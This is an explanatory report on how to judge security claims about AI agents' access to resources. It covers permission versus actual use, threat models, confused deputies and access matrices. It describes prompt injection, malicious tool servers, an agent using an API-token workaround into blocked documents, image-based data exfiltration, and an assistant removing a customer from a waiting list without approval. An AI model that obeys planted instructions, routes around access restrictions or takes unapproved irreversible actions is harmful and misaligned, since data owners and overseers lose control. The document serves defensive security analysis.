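# Evidence standards for security claims about AI agents' access to resources

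## What "the agent has access" can mean

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Security reports often state that an agent "had access" to a database, a key or a network. The phrase can mean that a rule allowed the agent to use the resource, that a route to it existed, or that a request to it would have worked. It can also mean that the agent did use it, that data moved or changed as a result, or that somebody suffered a loss. Evidence for one of these claims may not show whether any of the others is true.

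The word "access" was ambiguous before AI agents existed. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives three definitions: the "ability and means" to interact with a system, an opportunity to use a resource, and, for formal models, an interaction in which information flows from one party to the other. An employee with a key to the archive has access in the first two senses, but not in the third until she reads something. Open Measure, a dictionary of identity-management terms, warns that the word can name either an ability or the event of using it, and recommends "to have access to" for the ability. That helps only a little with agents, because the ability itself may be a rule, a route or a request that would succeed.

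### Basic terms

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message on its own. An agent adds software, often called a harness, that passes instructions to the model, carries out the requests the model writes, and returns the results. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They note that the agent may fetch tools and data for the model several times before it returns a response. Access therefore belongs to the agent rather than the model. The same model can be used in one agent that reads a company's accounts and in another that reads only weather data.

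Ordinary automation also acts without a person at the keyboard. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, contrast a scheduled script with an agent that selects its tools and intermediate steps as it runs. An inspector can list most of what a simple script will do by reading it, but nobody can write the full list for an agent in advance, so what the agent could do and what it did need separate evidence. Tang and Saadé also point out that lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of another party and may legally bind that party, which the technical term does not imply.

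A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to outside services.

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do. A token is a piece of data that one system issues and another checks. It commonly has an expiry date and a scope, the set of operations it covers. Agents present keys and tokens to services and to one another, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Anyone who steals an agent's token can act under the agent's name.

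An access rule specifies which identity may do what to which resource. Shirey describes a system's rules as a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the allowed operations, such as "read" or "write". The rule is distinct from the decision that applies it by permitting or denying a request. NIST's glossary includes that decision among its definitions of access control. A system can make the decision wrongly or fail to make it.

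A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent's software can reach, whatever credentials the agent holds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, points out that a harness does not automatically provide a sandbox.

### Six claims about one mail assistant

Suppose a company runs a mail assistant, an agent that sorts incoming messages and drafts replies. An engineer set it up with another program's token, whose scope includes reading payroll records. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide lists a similar example of overly broad permissions, an email assistant with write access to any inbox. A reviewer finds the token and writes that the mail assistant "has access to payroll", which could mean any of six things.

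- Permission: The payroll system's access rules allow the mail assistant's identity to read payroll records.
- Reach: A working network route leads from the mail assistant's environment to the payroll system.
- Invocability: If the mail assistant, with its present settings, requests a payroll record, the payroll system returns it.
- Actual use: On 3 March the mail assistant requested payroll records from the company's live system, which returned forty of them.
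- Effect: The mail assistant copied the bank details of those forty employees into an email to a supplier.
- Realised harm: One of the forty employees lost a month's salary because a person who saw that email used her bank details for fraud.

Permission is what the written access rules allow an identity to do. A claim that an agent has permission to read payroll data is false if the rules in force at the time contain no entry allowing it, or contain a prohibition that overrides that entry. A log with no payroll requests does not count against the claim, since a permission can go unused for years. Deciding which rules to check is harder. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The policy records both limits correctly, but the credential made from it carries only a general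 permission to send mail. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still let a message to Bob through. Because the credential permits what the policy forbids, a claim of permission has to name the rule it relies on.

Reach means that a working route exists from the agent's environment to the resource. The agent lacks reach if a firewall drops the traffic, the sandbox has no outbound network, or the resource is offline. Reach doesn't require a credential, so a login page is within reach even if it rejects every login attempt.

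Invocation goes further, because the agent sends a request and the resource acts on it. Calling payroll invocable is a capability claim, meaning a claim that the agent can do something under stated conditions. The claim would be false if the token had expired, or if the payroll system waited for a human approval that never came. It also depends on the model. An engineer who tries the token by hand learns that the system accepts it, but not that the assistant would compose the right request. Even a successful test doesn't show that the agent is permitted to make the request. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a research agent can construct a valid order to a broker, but its rules prohibit it from placing one.

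Actual use is an invocation that took place on a real system rather than a purpose-built test target. The sentence about 3 March is false if the payroll system refused the request, if the records came from a test copy with invented employees, or if some other program sent the request. The last is possible here because two programs hold the same token, and a log that records only the token does not show which one sent the request. Sometimes nobody knows whether actual use occurred. Zhou and Zhang discuss a request that times out, where the agent receives no reply but the service may have completed the work. Withdrawing the agent's permission at that point blocks a second attempt but does not show whether the first succeeded.

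An effect is a change to something or a disclosure to someone. If a mail filter stopped the message to the supplier, the assistant used payroll but disclosed nothing to that supplier. According to OpenAI's guide, when the model runs on a provider's servers, the harness may send retrieved data and tool results to that provider. Reading a record can therefore send it outside the company. Whether this counts as a disclosure depends on the company's agreement with the provider. A report is clearer if it names the recipient, since "disclosed" alone could refer to either the provider or the supplier.

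Realised harm is a loss that a person or organisation actually suffered. The claim is false if nobody lost anything, or if the thief took the bank details from somewhere else. Of the six claims, only this one always needs evidence about events outside the computer systems.

Permission, reach and invocability are conditions that last for a period, and the company can end them by withdrawing the token or closing the route. Use, effect and harm are events, so a repair made in April does not change what happened on 3 March. As Zhou and Zhang observe, revoking access does not recall information that a recipient already has.

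### Why the six claims are not a ladder

A claim in this list often presupposes the ones above it, but there are important exceptions.

An agent can have authority without permission. Authority means everything an agent can bring about, including through other programs or people that act on its requests. Karp (2026), a computer scientist, gives an example in a mailing-list discussion. If a program has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, the program has the authority to make that update, even if no rule mentions the program and the database together. Zhou and Zhang use "authority" differently, for the scope of what someone *may* do, which is closer to permission. In the payroll case, suppose the company takes away the token and closes the network route. The assistant can still write to a personnel department reporting program that reads payroll and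 answers questions by email. The assistant now has no permission to use payroll and cannot reach it or invoke it directly, but salaries can still appear in its outgoing mail.

An agent and the person instructing it can also have different permissions. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, an agent installs software updates and has broad write access to the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent had permission to delete the logs but the insider did not, so "access was permitted" is true only of the agent. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy.

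An agent can also have permission to use a resource it can't reach, as when its token is valid but a firewall blocks the connection. If someone has left a database open to every request, the agent can use it even though no rule ever granted permission.

A failed attempt can still do damage. Suppose that the mail assistant's token has expired and the assistant retries it thousands of times on payday. The payroll system refuses every request, but handling them slows it down, and forty people are paid late even though the assistant has read and disclosed nothing. OpenAI's guide calls this runaway execution, meaning repeated actions that disrupt services or run up costs, and includes it among the failures that companies should test for. The Australian guide describes a similar case, in which agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until their calls strain the system. A report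 that counts only successful invocations would miss such cases. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests record both blocked requests and violations that went through, and keep the two separate.

### Who makes the claims, and what decisions rest on them

Developers and the companies that run agents are well placed to make claims about permission and reach, because they can read their own settings. Acting on these claims is usually easy. The reviewer who found the payroll token can have its scope narrowed the same afternoon, without showing that the assistant ever used it.

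Evaluators, who test agents before or after release, mostly make claims about invocability. A developer may delay a release or add a safeguard because of these claims, so it matters whether the test conditions resemble real use. Security firms make similar claims about products that others have built. The maker must then repair the product, and its customers must decide whether to keep using it in the meantime. A firm that sells protection also has a commercial reason to prefer the broadest reading of "access".

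An organisation that has had an incident must make claims about use and effect, because the decisions to notify people, restore records and call in investigators depend on them. If the company in the example treats the token itself as a disclosure, it will alarm forty employees about an email that nobody sent. If it takes a clean log as proof that the assistant had no permission, it will leave the token in place.

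OpenAI's guide provides different measures for planning and for response. Before deployment, it calls for three measures of what could happen: an agent's reachable surface (the data, systems and actions open to it), its blast radius (the harm still possible once controls apply) and its maximum completed effect (the worst outcome it can produce before someone or something else must decide). After an incident, it recommends that responders connect the attempt, the policy decision and the effect, so that they can tell a blocked attempt from a completed one. However, it also recommends basing severity on both blast radius and completed effect, which is sensible for setting priorities but combines possible and actual harm in a single rating.

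The Australian guide, issued by six agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It presents its scenarios as examples of what could go wrong, not as records of events. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about a real case that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant had altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. These are claims of actual use and effect, but the agency attributes them to a news report, which is less direct evidence than the gym's own records. A claim of realised harm, such as that the removed customer missed a class, would need evidence about that customer.

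## The threat model: the conditions under which a claim holds

The capability claim "The mail assistant can disclose payroll data" is neither true nor false until its conditions are stated. It almost certainly holds under some conditions, because an engineer with every password and enough time could make the assistant send anything it can fetch. It almost certainly doesn't hold under all conditions, because an expired token would stop the assistant. Two reviewers can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts if one is thinking of a stranger who writes to the public enquiries address and the other of an employee with a company account.

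A threat model defines the conditions under which a security claim holds: who or what causes the unwanted act, what they start with, what they are after and which safeguards are on. Once a report fixes these, a test can contradict the claim. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued in January 2026, asks the public how threats vary with the model's capability, the harness, the tools, the hosting and the use. A result for one combination of these factors may not hold for another.

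### The fields of a threat model

Suppose the company tests its mail assistant. It builds a copy of its systems, gives the assistant the same token, and fills the payroll copy with invented employees. A tester then puts a message asking for one employee's bank details in the assistant's mailbox. Seven fields describe the test conditions.

- Source: Who or what causes the unwanted act. Here the tester plays a person who writes to the assistant.
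- Starting position: What the source knows and holds at the outset. The tester has read the assistant's settings, so the message uses the payroll tool's internal name. It also shows an employee's address as the sender.
- Target: The resource and its owner. The target is a set of invented bank details in a payroll copy that the company owns.
- Tools and permissions: What the agent can call, and with which credentials. The assistant can read mail, send replies and query payroll with the token.
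- Safeguards: Which protections are on. The payroll system checks the token as usual. The company also has a filter that screens outside mail for planted instructions, but the tester puts the message straight into the mailbox, so the filter never sees it.
- Budget: How many attempts, and how much time and money, the source may spend. The tester sends the message twenty times, each time in a fresh session.
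- Success: The outcome that counts. The assistant must send the sender a reply containing the correct bank details.

Suppose the assistant sends the details in four of the twenty attempts. The number might have been higher if the tester had counted every payroll query as a success, because the assistant could look up the details and then decline to send them.

The description should name the owner because only the owner can consent to a test, and often only they have the logs that would confirm the result. If an outside firm runs the company's payroll, the company's consent is not enough.

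A threat model can easily describe the agent's tools too narrowly. The *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains online identity standards, points out that an agent running on a user's own device inherits the local files, browser sessions and workplace credentials there. A list of the tools in the agent's settings would leave most of these out. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, lists the agent's memory and its actual and potential levels of autonomy among the things that reports of agent security incidents should contain. In the payroll test, an assistant that remembers earlier messages might carry an instruction from one session into the next, and twenty fresh sessions would not reveal this.

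The number of attempts matters because an agent can respond differently to identical requests. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a filing by Princeton researchers, gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. If each payroll message succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the rest, an attacker who may send ten has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of at least one success. Reported success rates of 20 per cent and 89 per cent can therefore describe the same agent, depending on how many attempts the attacker is allowed.

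### Four sources of an unwanted act

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider can influence an agent without logging in to anything, by placing instructions in material the agent will later read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the agent in the conversation itself. The indirect attack works because the harness gives the model one continuous text containing the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email the agent has fetched. The model cannot reliably separate the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. If a sentence in the email is worded as an order, the model may write a tool request that carries it out, and the harness then runs the request with the agent's own credentials. NIST also calls the indirect attack agent hijacking, and lists emails, websites and code repositories as possible locations for the planted text.

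A malicious user is someone who is allowed to instruct the agent and uses it to get something they are not allowed to have. One example is the insider in the Australian guide who asked an agent to clean up the firewall logs. After an incident, it can be hard to tell whether a malicious user or something else caused it. The OpenID Foundation reports that people often let agents use their passwords and tokens, and that some insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then show the adjuster's name even if a planted instruction or the agent's own error caused the decision.

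Sometimes the model or a tool is compromised. An attacker may poison a model's training data or build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Tools are easier to tamper with, since many agents use tools written by strangers. The OpenID Foundation describes a tool server that offers a random fact each day, works normally at first, and later changes to extract data. It also cites demonstrations in which Invariant Labs took login keys and configuration files from Claude Desktop and Cursor. These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not that it has been used against real victims.

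The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a US think tank, reports that the security firm Koi.ai found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700 (about one in thirteen) in ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The count does not show how many people installed a malicious skill or what they lost.

A tool's description is also part of the model's input, so a malicious description overlaps with indirect prompt injection. But the tool's author starts with control of a component that the company chose to install, while the outsider who sends an email controls only the message.

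An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is attacking. It may satisfy the literal wording of a goal in a way the person who set it did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. As far as the published account shows, no attacker was involved when the assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list.

### How official categories divide the sources

NIST's request sorts the new risks of agents into three categories: adversarial attacks during training or use, models with intentional backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. It sets aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. NIST is also not seeking comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, unless the misuse bears directly on the security of agent systems.

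*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a later document, has a narrower scope. NIST published it in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers incidents during the training and evaluation of what it calls super intelligence (SI) agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The two documents treat the four sources as follows.

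| Source | January request | October key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants text | Adversarial attack during use | Instructed, so not the primary cause of a control incident |
| Malicious user | Adversarial attack, if the user attacks the agent's own system; misuse for cyberattacks is generally out of scope | Probably instructed, as a hostile user is an adversarial source |
| Compromised model or tool | Poisoned data is an adversarial attack; an intentional backdoor has its own category | An intentional backdoor makes the action instructed |
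| Agent exceeding its task, no attacker | Uncompromised model that still threatens security | Uninstructed, and a control incident if significant and contrary to the operator's controls |

Under the October definition, a mail assistant that sends bank details to a stranger because of a planted instruction has caused a security breach but not, by that alone, a control incident. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "rogue action" as a security concern and names prompt injection as a core driver of it. A count of rogue actions in the Forum's sense would therefore include hijacked agents that a count of control incidents leaves out.

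NIST's request for information drew more than 930 comments, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) describes wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, that concern about those threats is a barrier to adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. The commenters chose to write, and many sell agents or products to secure them, so their agreement does not measure how often attacks occur.

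*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a think-tank review, counts over 80 of the comments as substantive and calls indirect prompt injection the consensus top threat.

The individual filings contain disagreements. The Princeton researchers object to the request's focus on models with misaligned objectives, because an inconsistent agent can do damage without a misaligned objective. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe a separate debate over agent identity, in which many commenters want each agent to have its own verifiable credentials but several promote their own designs as the foundation. They also report that Anthropic and Microsoft find the existing federal definitions of an incident a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm. The October document quotes one of those definitions, which covers events that endanger information "without lawful authority" or that violate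 security policies. If the mail assistant has permission to read payroll and mistakenly sends a salary figure to the wrong colleague, neither condition clearly applies.

### One payroll test under three threat models

In the payroll test, the assistant disclosed the details in four of twenty attempts. This result supports different claims depending on whose actions the company is worried about.

The first case is an employee who is allowed to write to the assistant but not to read payroll. She has a company address, her mail bypasses the outside filter, and she knows the payroll tool's name because the assistant lists its tools to any colleague who asks. The test closely reproduced these conditions, so it supports the claim that an employee without payroll permission can obtain a colleague's bank details through the assistant. In this trial, one message in five succeeded.

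A stranger who knows only the public enquiries address is in a weaker position than the tester. The stranger's message would have to pass the filter and would show an outside address, and the stranger wouldn't know the tool's internal name. The test supports only the claim that the assistant might act on a message like the tester's if one reached the mailbox. Before claiming that a stranger can extract payroll data, the company would have to send messages from outside, with the filter on, using only information a stranger could know.

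In a third threat model there is no attacker, but the assistant might look up salaries while answering an ordinary question about travel expenses. All twenty messages asked for bank details, so none tested this. The four successes still show that the token worked, that the route was open and that the assistant could compose a valid request. They support the claim that the payroll system would not block the assistant if it made a request that no message called for. To find out whether it makes such requests, the company would need to give it ordinary messages and check the payroll log for them.

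The test therefore gives the company good reason to withdraw the token, which would help under all three threat models. But the test is a poor basis for telling customers that outsiders can read the payroll, or managers that the assistant looks at salaries on its own.

### An auditor who has the source code

An auditor often knows more than an attacker would. The company may give the auditor the harness's source code, the settings and the filter's rules, and the auditor may find in a day a weakness that an outsider would find only after months, or never. A developer may reply that the finding is unrealistic because no outsider has the code.

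Whether that reply succeeds depends on how the auditor used the code. If the auditor used it only to find the weakness, and the final message contains nothing secret, a stranger who wrote the same message would get the same result. The finding then shows that outsiders can exploit the weakness, but not how long they would take to discover it. If the message contains a secret, such as the payroll tool's internal name, the finding applies only to people who know the secret. The auditor can check whether the message works without the name by removing it and sending the message again.

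The tool's name may also not stay secret. A former employee may remember it, and the assistant may reveal it to anyone who asks. If the harness is open source, outsiders already have the code, although they may still lack the company's settings. NIST raises a related difficulty in its request by asking whether documentation for people who build on a model differs between open and closed systems, and which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. A public report that prints the tool's name lets future attackers start with more knowledge than the attacker it describes.

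A failed attack, unlike a successful one, is stronger evidence when the attacker knew more about the system. If an auditor with the full source code tries hard and cannot make the assistant disclose anything, that is better evidence that strangers will fail too than if the auditor had known as little as they do. The result still covers only the attacks that the auditor tried.

### A test with production safeguards off

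Evaluators sometimes test a model with the finished product's safeguards switched off. NIST's request distinguishes controls in the model (such as measures that help it resist planted instructions), controls in the surrounding system (such as tool restrictions and monitoring), and human oversight (such as approval of consequential actions). A tester might switch off one of these and leave the others running, so a report has to name the ones that were off.

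There are good reasons to test a model without its production safeguards. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and a filter can fail or be missing from another company's installation. Some organisations also normally work with models that have reduced safeguards. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that the October practices are aimed especially at models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. A laboratory that trains such a model has to contain it as it is, so a test without production safeguards measures the laboratory's own risk quite directly.

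The same result does not apply to customers of the finished product. Suppose the assistant obeys one in five of the tester's messages when there is no mail filter, and the product's filter stops nine in ten of them. Multiplying the two rates gives a 2 per cent chance that a message succeeds, but this assumes that the assistant obeys messages that pass the filter as often as it obeys the rest. The true figure would be lower if vaguely worded messages pass more easily but are obeyed less often, as they may be. It would be higher if an attacker looks for wording that both passes the filter and gets the assistant to obey.

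That attacker is a serious possibility. According to filings cited by Wallsten and Oh Lam, adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, got past defences against prompt injection and similar attacks more than 90 per cent of the time. The figure applies to a persistent attacker who can learn from failures, not to a stranger who sends one email. Still, it means that a filter's success against a fixed set of old messages is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. A claim about the protected assistant needs a test in which the filter is on and the tester is free to rewrite the messages after each failure.

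If the assistant discloses nothing with the filter off, it will probably disclose nothing with the filter on. This inference holds only if the tester tried seriously to make it disclose something and the finished product gives the assistant no tools that it lacked in the test.

### The objection to narrow threat models

A developer that chooses its own threat model can choose one under which its product will pass. The company in the example could test only attacks by strangers, allow each stranger one email, keep the filter on, and announce that it found no way to extract payroll data. The announcement would be accurate, but any employee could still obtain a colleague's bank details. Official definitions can have a similar effect. A laboratory that published only its number of control incidents, as the October document defines them, could report zero for a year in which planted instructions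 repeatedly hijacked its agents.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, asked NIST for flexible guidance because an agent's risk depends on how and where people use it and how much autonomy it has. TechNet is right about what risk depends on, and this is why security claims should state their conditions. But flexible guidance may also let companies choose the conditions under which their own products are tested.

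Readers can check a narrow scope if the report includes it. They can compare the list of people the company tested against with the list of people who can write to the assistant, notice that employees are missing from the first, and ask for the missing test. If the report gives only the sentence "We found no way to extract payroll data", with no threat model, they have nothing to compare. The widest possible threat model would not help either. An attacker with unlimited time, money and inside knowledge would defeat almost any product, so readers could not use the result to tell whether a company had been careful.

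This reply is right about what a report should contain, but it assumes that somebody can make the challenge. A customer usually cannot read a vendor's settings or run the agent with its filter off. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, who could do both if the vendor let them. A company can also make the omissions easy to find by listing the sources it did not test and explaining why. For the payroll test, that list would include strangers writing from outside, compromised tools, and an assistant that exceeds its task unprompted.

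## Permission and reach: what settings, code and network routes show

An auditor can learn a good deal about the mail assistant without running it, by reading the company's access rules, its firewall and sandbox settings, and the harness's tool list and code. Security engineers call this static evidence. It can settle a claim about permission, but it is less reliable for reach, which it can overstate or understate. It also reveals little about what the model will do.

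### An access matrix for payroll

Suppose the token the engineer gave the mail assistant belongs to a program that prints payslips. An analyst copies the company's rules into an access matrix, which is a grid of identities and resources. The matrix also includes the personnel department's reporting program.

| Identity | Company mailbox | Payroll records | Reporting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | read, send | none | send questions |
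| Payslip program | none | read | none |
| Reporting program | send | read | (itself) |
| Payroll manager | read, send | read, write, grant | send questions |

The mail assistant's row is empty in the payroll column, so the assistant's own identity has no permission to read payroll. The analyst then checks the assistant's credentials and finds the payslip program's token. The payroll system identifies callers by their tokens, so when the assistant presents this one, the system will apply the payslip program's row, which allows reading. Neither row allows writing, so if the assistant can present only these two identities, the analyst can conclude that it cannot change a salary directly.

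The analyst next checks the route to the payroll server. The firewall allows connections from the assistant's server, the tool list includes a payroll query, and the harness's code passes queries on without asking anyone to approve them. Any of these checks could have contradicted the claim that the assistant can read payroll, but none did, so the analyst can predict that a request would succeed if the token is still valid.

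A real company may have thousands of identities, groups within groups, and prohibitions that override permissions. Cloud providers therefore offer access analysers, which use the written policies to work out who could use a resource. Some also compare the permissions an identity holds with those it has used over a set period. The two often differ widely. For example, the payslip program is allowed to read any record at any hour, but it needs each record only once a month. An unused permission is a good candidate for removal, but it is not a sign that anything went wrong, and an agent that has not used it for three months could still use it tomorrow. The comparison would also be misleading here, because the analyser would attribute the mail assistant's requests to the payslip program.

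Permissions can outlast the task that needed them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, sorts a coding agent's possible operations into four nested sets, from broadest to narrowest: those for which a tool exists, those whose resource the agent can reach, those the policy allows now or could allow after a further grant, and those the agent can execute now. If the agent needs a file for only one step, operations on that file should leave the narrowest set when the step ends. His prototype withdrew such temporary permissions and rejected all ten later attempts to reuse them, while a comparison system with the same grants but no withdrawal allowed all ten. These were controlled tasks with rules written in advance, so the result shows that withdrawal works but not how often agents reuse old permissions. Analysts should still record when they read the settings, because permissions can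 change during a single task.

### From permission to authority

The matrix covers what each identity may do directly. Authority also includes what an agent can bring about through others. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains how much of an agent's authority an analyst can derive from the rules. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies, so Bob has authority to read the file. His authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and write to Bob, and also on Alice's behaviour, which no access rule records.

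An analyst who knows only the rules has to assume that every program passes on whatever it can. Miller and Shapiro point out that the analysis can then answer only with a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If no chain of permitted interactions leads from payroll to the mail assistant, payroll data cannot reach the assistant by any route the rules cover. If there is a chain, the data may or may not travel along it.

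If the company takes away the token and closes the network route, the reporting program still links payroll to the assistant, so the answer is "maybe". The analyst can narrow that answer by reading the program's code. If the program gives only average salaries for groups of at least ten people, no single answer contains one person's pay, but two answers together might reveal it. If ten people earn 3,000 a month on average, and the same ten together with Ana earn 3,100 on average, then Ana earns 11 × 3,100 − 10 × 3,000, or 4,100. The analyst would have to check whether the program also blocks queries about overlapping groups.

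If the reporting program were an agent, its code would not determine which questions it answers, because that would depend on a model's output at run time. The analyst could only say "maybe" until someone tested the program. A "no" is reliable only if the matrix is complete, and Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, in which a program leaks information through, for example, the timing of its actions.

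### The confused deputy

A program with more authority than the person instructing it can do damage even when every access rule is correct. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* named this problem. He calls his account of events at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory.
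2. Staff wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in that directory, so they gave it a licence to write to any file there.
3. The directory also held the company's billing file.
4. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

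An access matrix for Tymshare would have looked reasonable. The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler needed to write in its own directory. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. He adds that the debugging output code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. An auditor who had approved the code before then would have had to review it again, even though the code itself had not changed.

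Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. In this sense, which is older than the one in "capability claim", a capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. Instead of typing the output file's name, the user would give the compiler a capability for that file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks.

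The mail assistant is in the compiler's position when an employee who is not allowed to read payroll asks it for a colleague's bank details, because the assistant makes the request with its own token. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem. They recommend keeping two diagrams, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information comes from and can flow. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent may read it and the text in it can steer the agent. The payroll matrix corresponds only to the diagram of authority, so it has no row for strangers who write to the enquiries address, even though their text reaches the model. An auditor therefore needs to list who can write to each source the assistant reads.

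### Whether a right can spread

The matrix shows what identities may do today. The company may also want to know whether someone outside the personnel department could ever gain permission to read payroll. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question for access matrices in general in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). In their model, users and programs change the matrix through commands. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then performs one or more operations, such as entering a right, deleting one, or creating a new user, program or file. For example, a command could be "if X owns file F, let Y read F". A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not contain it.

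Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system in this model, whether a given right can leak. They did so by building a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of access rules. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a program in the matrix, the symbol in that cell becomes a right the program holds over itself, and each program owns its neighbour. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new program whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every machine.

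More restricted models escape the result.

- One operation per command: Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the proof wrongly ignored deletions, and they supplied a corrected one. Few real systems qualify, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.
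- No creation: If commands cannot create anything, the matrix can take only finitely many forms, and an algorithm can in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the system.
- A specially designed system: In the same year, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the question takes time proportional to the system's size.

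Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 result as showing that the calculation is never possible. It is easy for the payroll matrix, where the right to read can spread because the payroll manager can grant it. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted people from the matrix before asking whether a right can spread. If the manager is removed and nobody else can change the rules, no new permission to read payroll can appear. The question gets harder if agents may create other agents and give them tokens, because the proof relies on creation. An analyst can then ask a narrower question, such as whether the right can leak within the next five changes. The number of sequences to check is then finite, though possibly very large.

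### Permitted routes that fail and unlisted routes that work

Static evidence overstates what an agent can do when something the analyst never saw, such as a sandbox setting, blocks a permitted route. A scope's name can also overstate access. An administrator's token with the scope "read mail" may still be unable to open other people's mailboxes, because the mail service also checks each mailbox's permissions.

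SCL's *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* describes testers who should have been able to view a particular file under SharePoint's permissions but had no way to open it. They asked the AI agent for the file, and it printed the contents, including passwords. Before the company installed the agent, a list of permissions would have overstated what the testers could read. Once the agent was installed, a list of blocked routes would have wrongly suggested that they couldn't read the file.

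TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case in which a second route led to the same kind of error. A company had connected an AI assistant to its systems through the Model Context Protocol, and the connection appeared to block the assistant from Confluence, where the company stored internal documents. An employee asked whether creating an API token, a credential for calling the service directly, would give the assistant another way in. The assistant confirmed that it worked. An auditor who had examined only the official connection would have concluded that the assistant couldn't reach the documents. The employee suggested the workaround, so the case doesn't show that the assistant looks for ways around restrictions. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose product observed the incident, so it is weaker evidence than the company's own records would be.

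Sometimes the extra route runs through another program. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, and when the user opened a message, the mail program contacted outside servers to fetch them. Those requests could carry data, so the agent had the authority to get data to outsiders without having permission to write to them. In an access matrix, the permission to email the user looks harmless because the only recipient already has the data.

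*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps in two commercial agent products that IBM Research tested in 2025. One product let its agent run only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs, so the list greatly understated what the agent could do. Its developers had also relied on the surrounding cloud systems for protection, but once the testers controlled the agent's environment, they could reach storage that held copies of other customers' code. These tests show that an approved list describes what the developers intended, and that someone has to examine what each command on it can do. Two products are too few to show how common such gaps are.

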